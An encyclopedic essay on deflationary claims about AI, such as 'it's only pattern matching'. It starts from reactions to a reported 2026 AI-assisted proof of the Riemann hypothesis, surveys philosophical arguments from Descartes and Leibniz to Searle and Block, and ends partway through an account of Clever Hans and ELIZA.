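# Deflationary arguments about AI capabilities: "it's only pattern matching" and how to judge such claims

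## What deflationary arguments say about AI

Critics who make deflationary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) claim that a system's performance shows less ability, understanding or progress than it appears to. They often sum up the argument in a short phrase, such as that the system is only matching patterns, only predicting the next word, only searching fast, or only copying what people wrote. Critics have made such arguments since the first chatbots of the 1960s, and philosophers made similar ones about machines long before computers existed. Some of these arguments proved right, others failed, and many contained no testable claim. Most recent ones concern language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

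### One proof and three dismissals

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained it by imagining a lottery in which each whole number x above 1 has an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. According to the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n stays within about √n of what the lottery would give, ignoring logarithmic factors.

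The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. A day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof.

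Critics were just as quick to dismiss the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but likened it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an "amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way". Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede objected in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one does not. The Association for Human Mathematics, a mathematicians' group, complained in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity".

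"Brute force", "empty" and "little more than" are used here like the word "just". They place the proof low on a scale without naming the scale. Marcus was judging how far the method carries over to fields such as biology or business, while De Toffoli and Duede were judging what human readers can learn. The association cared about accountability and who controls the machines. Its members fear the growing power of AI, so "publicity" in their statement does not mean that the system is weak. The same proof can rank at the bottom of one scale and near the top of another. Aaronson, whose title mocks people who call language models parrots, agreed with De Toffoli and Duede that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", but he still ranks the proof among the wonders of the age. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever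 (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, regard the step from "it is an X" to "it is just an X" as a plain fallacy.

### How developers build a language model

Many deflations rest on facts about how these systems work, and the facts have changed since the best-known phrases came into use.

Developers first train a network to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its billions of internal numbers, to make the token that really came next more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over an enormous body of text. To produce new text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Each run consists largely of multiplying matrices,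 which are grids of numbers.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that a user who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to follow them in the public body of human text. The model continues with "Neil Armstrong". It completes "Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire" in the same way, although one answer concerns the real Moon and the other a novel. Shanahan also distinguishes the bare model from the system around it. A bare model does not hold conversations. The simple chatbot in his example can answer questions because a hidden passage before the user's question sets up a dialogue between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent, which makes an answer the likely continuation.

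After this first stage, developers turn the text predictor into a polite assistant by training it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model's parameters to favour answers that score well.

Developers later added reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as sums with a known result, programs that must pass tests, and proofs that Lean must accept. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The reward depends on the outcome, so the model does not need human text to match. Models trained this way write out long intermediate steps before answering and are called reasoning models.

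Developers also use the model as an agent. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or check a proof in Lean. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for thousands of rounds.

"It predicts the next word" fully describes the training task of the first stage. It also describes the form of the output at every later stage, since an agent still writes one token at a time, and Shanahan noted that his point also holds for models trained with human feedback. But the phrase leaves out what the later stages reward and the tools an agent can use. Shanahan denied that the bare model has beliefs mainly because it has no access to anything outside the text against which its words could be measured. An agent that receives an error message from a proof checker does have such a measure, at least within mathematics.

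### What a deflation may target

A critic who calls an AI system's achievement hollow may be denying any of several things, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

The most direct deflationary arguments question whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and who deserves credit for it. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote that no mathematician could confirm the Riemann proof with full certainty. Lean certification later that day resolved this doubt as far as checking can. On credit, Marcus stressed "extensive *human* guidance". Alpöge's letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in part in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, partly supports him. Alpöge chose the line of attack, a combination of two ideas from a simplified setting, and found the right situation in which to try it. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the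 finish line". Marcus also called the proof inelegant because of its length, which he gave as 250,000 pages. Frank Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had meant that figure as a joke and that the real one is about 60,000.

Critics may accept the result but question how far the skill extends to problems unlike those met in training. Marcus pointed out that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library that hundreds of people spent years building, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Both treat checkability as the limit of these methods, but they disagree about how many important things can be checked. Yudkowsky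 includes the improvement of AI itself among them.

In deflationary arguments, "understanding" may refer to the machine's understanding or to its readers'. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) responded to the claim that this was an unprecedented leap in machine reasoning by saying it was "nothing of the sort". But they argue from a principle about people, that a theorem joins mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that human attention is scarce. Even if they are right about this, the manuscripts could still show a leap in machine reasoning.

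Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that one can ascribe beliefs to a language model in a thin sense, in which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. Consciousness, or subjective experience, requires much more, and they advise caution about ascribing it. In their terms, an inflationist accepts that at least some mental descriptions fit a language model, and a deflationist denies it. Most people judge one description at a time, so the same person may be an inflationist about belief and a deflationist about pain.

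Other deflationary arguments concern the pace of progress and AI's effects on the world. On the effects, Marcus quoted the remark that solving the hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". That is true, but it is irrelevant to how hard the proof was.

A deflationary claim can be right about a result but misleading about the pace of progress. In August 2026, soon after Anthropic published a paper in which Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, some people mistook the result for a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* corrected them, saying the famous problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The article was right that Claude had not proved the hypothesis, but that sentence was a poor guide to the pace of progress, since the proof arrived three months later.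 Forecasters also misjudged the pace. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s as late as July and to about 2035 just before the announcement, though some of those forecasts were probably stale. Another August essay, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, granted that AI was producing "stunning mathematical results" but called the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". One proof does not settle a comparison of overall ability, but "nowhere near" had become hard to defend by November, when an experienced mathematician reported that the model had outpaced him.

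### The common styles

Deflationary arguments also differ in the kind of reasoning they use. Some start from a low-level description of the machinery. The writer Cal Newport, in a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, traced ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications" and concluded that the system imitates and does not create. His account of the arithmetic is correct, but his conclusion also requires the premise that nothing made of multiplications can create.

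Another kind of argument appeals to how models are trained. In the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text expresses any intent to communicate, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

Another deflationary argument compares language models to something simpler. Marcus once called them "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge said that prompt completion is "exactly what your mobile phone does". Others have compared them to a parrot or a blurry compressed image of the web. These comparisons are vivid, and they suggest that the model has the same limits as the simpler thing. Listeners know that a phone keyboard cannot prove a theorem, so they conclude without checking that a language model cannot either.

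Some critics point to silly errors. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the boy's surgeon then says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues describe how language models kept giving this answer even when users changed the story so that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. One user took this as proof that "AI is still at the point of pure regurgitation". The philosophers compare the mistake to a human one. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Other errors have simpler causes. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters.

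The last common style of argument downgrades a task once a machine has done it, a habit known as the AI effect. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs, the kind that Lean checks, as the gold standard. They suggest that the flood of AI-made formal proofs might lead mathematicians "to rethink what they really want from proofs". The timing of this suggestion is suspicious, but that alone does not refute it. DeMillo and Lipton, with Alan Perlis, made their case about the social processes around proofs in 1979, when no machine's success could have prompted it.

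### Origin arguments and robustness arguments

Most of these styles belong to one of two families, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological and robustness strategies. Etiological strategies, or origin arguments, appeal to how a system came about or how it produces its output. They include low-level description, appeals to training and most comparisons with simpler devices. Grzankowski and colleagues identify two versions. In the first, the system's history makes the mental explanation unnecessary. For example, a model that has learned from many human descriptions of feelings will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. In the second, the history rules the mental explanation out. Bender and colleagues argued this way about understanding, and so does anyone who holds that only a creature with a body can feel pain.

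A robustness argument treats a system's failures as evidence against an ability that its earlier successes suggested. A system with the ability would succeed across the whole range of tasks for which that ability is enough. When it fails at some of them, often after a trivial change of wording, the ability becomes a less likely explanation of the earlier successes. Teachers reason like this about a pupil who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's. They may suspect that the tutor reuses questions and the pupil has memorised the answers. The inference is weaker when something else explains the failure equally well, as the tokens do in the "strawberry" case. Downgrading the task fits neither family, since it questions how impressive the achievement is without disputing the ability.

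The families of argument differ most in whether they make predictions that could turn out wrong. Next-token prediction explains a model's correct answers and its mistakes equally well, so citing it doesn't help forecast either. A robustness argument predicts failures that others can look for. Both kinds can appear in a single paragraph. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, a mathematician refused to trust unchecked proofs from a language model because it is "just predicting what text will come next". The same writer had also asked several models about a specialised point in the theory of infinite-dimensional categories, and they had all made the same subtle mistake. A better model could get that point right, which would answer the second objection but not the first, because the model would still be predicting text.

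## Older arguments that a mechanism cannot think

### Descartes's two tests

Philosophers were predicting what machines would never do long before anyone built a computer. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), René Descartes described the bodies of animals and people as machines made by God. He wrote that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell that it differed in nature from the animal. But he argued that a machine in human shape would always fail one of two tests.

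One test Descartes proposed was language. He allowed that a machine might utter words, even words that suited what people did to it. It might ask what they wanted when touched in one place and cry out that it was hurt when touched in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever anyone said in its presence, as even "men of the lowest grade of intellect" can.

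Descartes's other test is range of action. He argued that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument" that can be used in any situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He therefore thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough organs to handle every situation in life. In his time, the phrase meant impossible in practice, though not self-contradictory.

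Descartes applied the same tests to animals. He argued that magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. He also didn't count an animal's superior skill at one task as a sign of mind, because a clock made of wheels and weights measures time better than we do. He concluded that an animal that beats us at some tasks but shows no skill at others has no reason at all, and that nature acts in it through its organs.

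The argument's weak premise is that every action needs its own organ. A general-purpose computer can take on a new task by running a new program, without any change to its parts. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought that people who complained about machines' narrow behaviour were in effect complaining about their small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare. He thought the complaint seemed natural because people had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English.

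Language models now give relevant replies on almost any subject, so Descartes's prediction about speech has failed. He never said what a machine would prove by passing. But he treated speech as what sets the dullest human being above the cleverest ape, so a follower who keeps his tests must either credit the machine with reason or explain why speech no longer counts. One possible explanation is that the wrong kind of internal process produces the speech.

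### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, looked inside. In section 17 of his *Monadology*, written in 1714, he supposes for the sake of argument that there is a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. He then imagines it enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. Paul Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, brings out a principle that Leibniz leaves unstated in that section. With the principle added, the argument has five steps:

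1. The sizes, shapes and motions of its parts explain everything that a machine does.
2. Enlarging the machine in proportion leaves its workings the same, so the visitor can inspect all of them.
3. The visitor finds only parts that push one another, and nothing that explains a perception.
4. A thing can have by nature only those properties that its nature can explain. (This is the unstated principle.)
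5. The machine therefore does not perceive, and perception must belong to something that has no parts.

The third step needs support, since the parts may produce a perception in a way the visitor failed to see. Leibniz warned in a 1702 reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle that failing to conceive a thing does not prove it impossible, and that ruling it out also requires showing where it conflicts with reason.

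Lodge thinks Leibniz probably found the conflict in the unity of perception. Leibniz defined a perception as a state that represents many things in a single, undivided thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains the idea with a mirror. The top of the mirror reflects the top of a person's body and the bottom reflects the bottom, so the image is only a collection of smaller images side by side. Every material thing has parts, so any representation in it would also be only a collection. Lodge finds a separate reason in other passages about the mill, which is that perceiving is an action and matter by itself is purely passive.

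On either reading, the argument depends on a theory of perception or of matter that a materialist would reject. Without such a theory, only the visitor's puzzlement remains, which many philosophers still share when they ask how anything physical could give rise to conscious experience. But the same puzzle applies to brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would see squirts of chemicals between neurons and nothing that explains an experience. Leibniz accepted this because he thought that brains do not perceive either, but a critic who believes that brains think cannot use the argument against computers alone.

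Another, simpler reply is that a visitor inside a giant mechanical calculator would see wheels turning but would not see any addition. To find the addition, the visitor would have to learn which wheel positions stand for which numbers. Leibniz designed a mechanical calculator, so he probably knew this about arithmetic, though he would have denied that perception works the same way.

He also used his explanatory principle against Isaac Newton. He argued that matter cannot naturally attract other matter at a distance because nobody can explain mechanically how it would. Physicists later accepted gravity without finding any parts that push. This counts against the principle in step 4, at least when "explain" means "explain by pushing", though it does not show that matter can think.

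### Lovelace's engine and Turing's answer

Another old complaint is that whatever a machine produces really comes from the people who set it up. The best-known version concerns the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never built. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article about it by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, with long notes of her own. In the last note to the *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate new truths.

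Lovelace saw value in the engine and expected it to influence science indirectly, because mathematicians who rearranged their formulas to suit it would see their subjects in a new light. She also observed that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it in reaction.

Turing answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machine she knew, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that learns. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with the right program and enough storage and speed, it could have imitated any digital machine that could originate something.

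Some people made the stronger objection that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work did not come from what they had been taught, or from following well-known general principles. If nothing that drew on earlier teaching counted as original, most human work would not be original.

Others said that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He expected critics to say that the creative act lay in his own surprise and reflected no credit on the machine, and he answered that being surprised takes just as much creativity when the cause is a person or a book. Dice surprise people too, so his stronger reply is his explanation of why people expect no surprises from a machine. They assume that a mind which grasps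 a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Anyone who believes this will see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles". But every theorem of Euclid's geometry follows from a short list of assumptions, and proving the theorems still took work after the assumptions were written down.

Turing also proposed a way to test whether a machine is only repeating what someone put into it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Turing imagined giving a sonnet-writing machine an oral examination, like those teachers use to check whether a pupil has learnt something "parrot fashion". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers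 that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if the machine kept answering this well, Jefferson would no longer call it "an easy contrivance".

Explaining how a machine works tends to make people less impressed by it. Turing wrote that when someone describes how a machine could do what critics had called impossible, the critics think the method is "really rather base", whatever it is, because it must be mechanical.

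### William James on bodily causes

The American psychologist and philosopher William James had attacked a similar reaction in lectures half a century earlier. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, James (1902) called the habit of dismissing a religious experience by naming its bodily cause "medical materialism". Medical materialists explained away Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as epilepsy and dismissed Saint Teresa as a hysteric.

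James first separated the question of how a state of mind arose from the question of what it is worth. He accepted that science could answer the first question and that every religious state has bodily conditions. But every other state of mind depends on the body just as much, including the scientist's theories and the atheist's doubts. If a bodily cause were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit all beliefs, including medical materialism. People who use the argument apply it only to beliefs they already dislike.

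James concluded that it is "quite illogical and arbitrary" to argue this way without first working out a theory that connects the value of a state of mind with particular kinds of bodily change. He recommended judging beliefs by their consequences rather than their origins. He noted that nobody in the natural sciences tries to refute a theory by showing that its author is neurotic, and that scientists test it by logic and experiment instead.

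The condition about a further theory matters because causes sometimes do discredit beliefs. When a man sees snakes on the wall after a week of heavy drinking, his doctor is right to discount them, knowing that drink produces such visions whether or not there are any snakes. Calling a thought "only" brain chemistry or an answer "only" arithmetic does not discredit it in this way, since chemistry and arithmetic can produce true results as well as false ones. But James's argument does not show that machines have experiences or beliefs, because he was defending the worth of experiences that everyone agreed people had.

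### Morgan's Canon and anthropodenial

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for deciding when to credit an animal with a mental ability. Under this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, one should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by putting his head between the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn. Tony used to look out through the gaps in the railings, and one day he happened to raise the latch with his head. Over many repetitions he made fewer useless movements, until he could open the gate at once. Trial, error and memory were enough to explain the trick, though a passer-by who hadn't seen him learn it might have supposed that he understood how the latch worked.

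Morgan's canon does not deny that animals have higher faculties. In a later edition, Morgan added that it allows a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the species has the faculty in question. He knew that it is often simpler to suppose that a dog reasons as its owner does than to reconstruct a long history of accidents and habits, and he did not defend the canon by claiming that the simplest explanation is always true.

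Researchers who follow the canon will seldom credit an animal with a mind it lacks, but they may deny one that it has. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal called the second error "anthropodenial", meaning blindness to the humanlike characteristics of animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of ourselves. He complained that when a tickled young chimpanzee laughed, scientists preferred to write "vocalized panting".

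De Waal also argued from simplicity. Chimpanzees and humans share a fairly recent ancestor, so if they behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes are at work in both. Otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two close relatives by different means. Morgan judged simplicity by the number of faculties an explanation requires and de Waal by the number of evolutionary changes, so their methods can support opposite conclusions about the same ape.

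De Waal's argument depends on kinship, so it doesn't directly support claims about machines, which share no ancestor with us. But his complaint about one-sided caution applies to machines too. A rule that guards only against overestimating them will produce underestimates, and how much those matter depends on what people do with the judgment.

Neither man ranked the faculties completely. It is easy to place habit below reasoning when a dog has learnt one trick, but much harder to say which explanation assumes less when the choice is between one general ability and thousands of separate habits.

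### The Chinese Room

Morgan and de Waal both treated behaviour as evidence about minds. The American philosopher John Searle denied that the right behaviour could ever establish that a computer has one. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to the work of the Yale researcher Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a person will say no, although this is never stated. Schank's program could give the same answer by drawing on stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story. Searle called this view "strong AI" and contrasted it with the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

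He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language of which he knows nothing. A rule book in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that people pass in, and he identifies them all purely by shape. The people outside call what they pass in "questions" and what he hands back "answers". The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

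1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Strong AI is therefore false.

Searle argued that a program alone cannot produce understanding because it specifies operations on symbols according to their form, or syntax, and no amount of syntax provides meaning. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines that do. He thought brains produce understanding through their biological causal powers, and he left it to science to discover whether other materials have the same powers.

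The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. It holds that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concluded that the system could not understand Chinese either, since it would be only a part of the man.

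Searle's critics reject that last step. Jack Copeland, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, compares the case to catching a cricket ball, where parts of the brain solve equations that the catcher could not solve. David Cole and Ned Block argue that a man who memorised the program would be more like two people in one head. Cole adds that the people outside might ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would express a memory and a personality that the program supplied, not Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence about whether anyone in the room understands it.

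Searle had considered a version of this reply, and wrote that the supposed Chinese-speaking part of him knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also warned that if information processing is enough for understanding, his stomach must understand something too. This is a fair objection to anyone who would count all information processing as understanding. It has less force against Cole, because a stomach, unlike the room, cannot hold a conversation. Even so, the systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's proof only by showing that there might be understanding in the room, and his critics have not proved that there is.

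Searle reached the same conclusion about more elaborate machines. Some critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. He replied that the man inside could handle the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols. Others proposed a program that copied every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man reproducing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and concluded that this system would not understand Chinese either.

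These answers show that the argument depends little on what a computer can do. Searle stipulated from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so nobody can use the Chinese Room to predict that a computer will fail at some task. A related thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller does predict a failure. In it, an octopus learns to imitate messages on an undersea cable but cannot respond properly to a message about an emergency.

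### Block's lookup machine

Searle does not say what the rules in his room's book are like. They might be as rich as a human mind, which is partly why the systems reply is hard to dismiss. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose workings are so simple that almost nobody would call it intelligent.

Block argued against an idea that people often draw from Turing, that intelligence is the capacity to pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block first improved the idea so that it no longer depended on how gullible the judge was, by defining intelligence as the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then argued that something could have that capacity without any intelligence.

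Suppose a test lasts an hour. People can type only a limited number of sentences in that time, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which everything one party says is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on to the end of the hour.

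Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly to anything. When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of for exactly that point in the conversation. He compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, a trick he found in a comic book, so none of the brilliance in his play is his own.

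This is why inner workings can matter. Two systems could respond alike to every possible remark, even if one worked out its answers and the other only retrieved them. If only the first is intelligent, no description of their behaviour can capture the difference. Block ruled out one kind of process without requiring any other, so an intelligent being need not work as we do. He imagined Martians whose minds run on quite different principles, and said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. He also accepted that if engineers built a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not its makers'.

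The machine is, however, impossibly large. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and arbitrarily supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Six sentences already allow 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block also described a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each possible remark. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, that machine still needs replies for 10⁷⁵⁰ sequences of remarks.

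Block replied that the size does not affect his argument. He was testing a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible. Other critics proposed amending the definition to count sensible replies as intelligent only if the system produces them without this explosive growth in size. Block answered that they had conceded his main point, since they were now judging the system partly by what goes on inside it. He is right about this, so the size objection does not refute his conclusion about the concept of intelligence.

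No physical lookup table could sustain open conversation, and this limits what anyone can infer about real systems. A lookup table is about as low a faculty as there could be, so Morgan's Canon would favour it if it were enough to explain the behaviour. But when a real system replies sensibly to a wide range of remarks that nobody foresaw, it must be doing something more economical than retrieving whole conversations, in some way reusing what it has stored to build new replies. That is not yet proof of intelligence, because retrieving whole conversations is only one unintelligent process among many.

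In a narrow test, a lookup table may be small. If examiners have only a few hundred questions, a system can store all the answers, and a suspicious observer should check whether it has. Block suggested that a mixture of stored conversations and simple verbal tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test, since people get bored, misread sentences and ramble. A good performance therefore deserves more weight when the system could have faced many different questions and its makers could have prepared for only a few of them.

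### Mechanism, origin and parsimony

Leibniz and Searle argue from mechanism. They hold that parts pushing one another, or rules for handling symbols, could never amount to perception or understanding, however well the machine performs. Lovelace argues from origin, tracing the engine's results to the people who give it orders. The medical materialists whom James criticised do the same when they trace a vision to a diseased brain. Morgan and de Waal both argue from parsimony, but de Waal reaches more generous conclusions.

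Descartes and Block each combine two kinds of argument. Descartes starts from the mechanism of bodily organs but rests his case on failures that anyone could observe, so his is an early robustness argument. Block uses mechanism to establish origin, because we must know how his machine finds its replies to know whose intelligence they show. Grzankowski and colleagues would call arguments from mechanism and from origin etiological. Arguments from parsimony are more provisional, because one new observation can show that the lower faculty was not enough to explain the behavior. If Tony had opened an unfamiliar gate at the first attempt, his skill with the latch would have needed a different explanation.

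## Clever Hans, ELIZA and shortcut-taking classifiers: deflations that were right

### Clever Hans

Morgan could explain how his terrier opened the gate because he had watched the dog learn. Ten years later, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed far more impressive. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught him to answer questions by tapping his right forefoot. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read, spell, work out days of the week and recognise musical notes. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made deliberate fraud unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

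The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle that autumn and described how in *Clever Hans*. He began with questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans tapped the number shown on a card correctly in 8% of 49 tests when no person could see the card, and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 when the experimenters repeated each problem knowing the answer. They alternated the two conditions, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

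Some of Hans's apparent successes had the same explanation. In a test where nobody present was supposed to know the answers, Hans gave the correct day of the week for 4 of 14 dates. His keeper, it turned out, had been standing there and knew those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out either.

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out which sense the horse was using. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. While he wore the blinders, he strained to see the questioner.

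Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without knowing it, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Hans even started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note.

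The cue also explained details that admirers had taken as signs of thought. Hans tapped faster when the answer was a large number, because von Osten bent further forward for large numbers. When the signal to stop came while his foot was already on its way down, Hans seemed about to make one tap too many and then to think better of it.

Hans could not count, and the deflationary explanation attributed his answers to another ability. He could detect movements that a professional animal trainer had missed, and he reacted to them in about a third of a second. Von Osten was furious with Hans when the first blinder tests failed, but by the next day he believed in the horse's intelligence as firmly as ever.

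### ELIZA worked by hand

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a deflationary argument about his own program. He built ELIZA, the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966. A person typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist.

As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program works in four steps:

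1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a short dictionary of keywords. Keywords have ranks, and the one with the highest rank decides what happens next.
2. It tries the decomposition rules listed under that keyword until one fits. A decomposition rule is a template that cuts the sentence into numbered parts.
3. It applies a reassembly rule, which builds the reply from stock words and some of those parts.
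4. If it finds no keyword, it types an all-purpose remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

The ranks matter in a sentence such as "I know everybody laughed at me", where both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If ELIZA responded to "I", it might type "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word often have someone specific in mind, so ELIZA instead types "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds much more perceptive.

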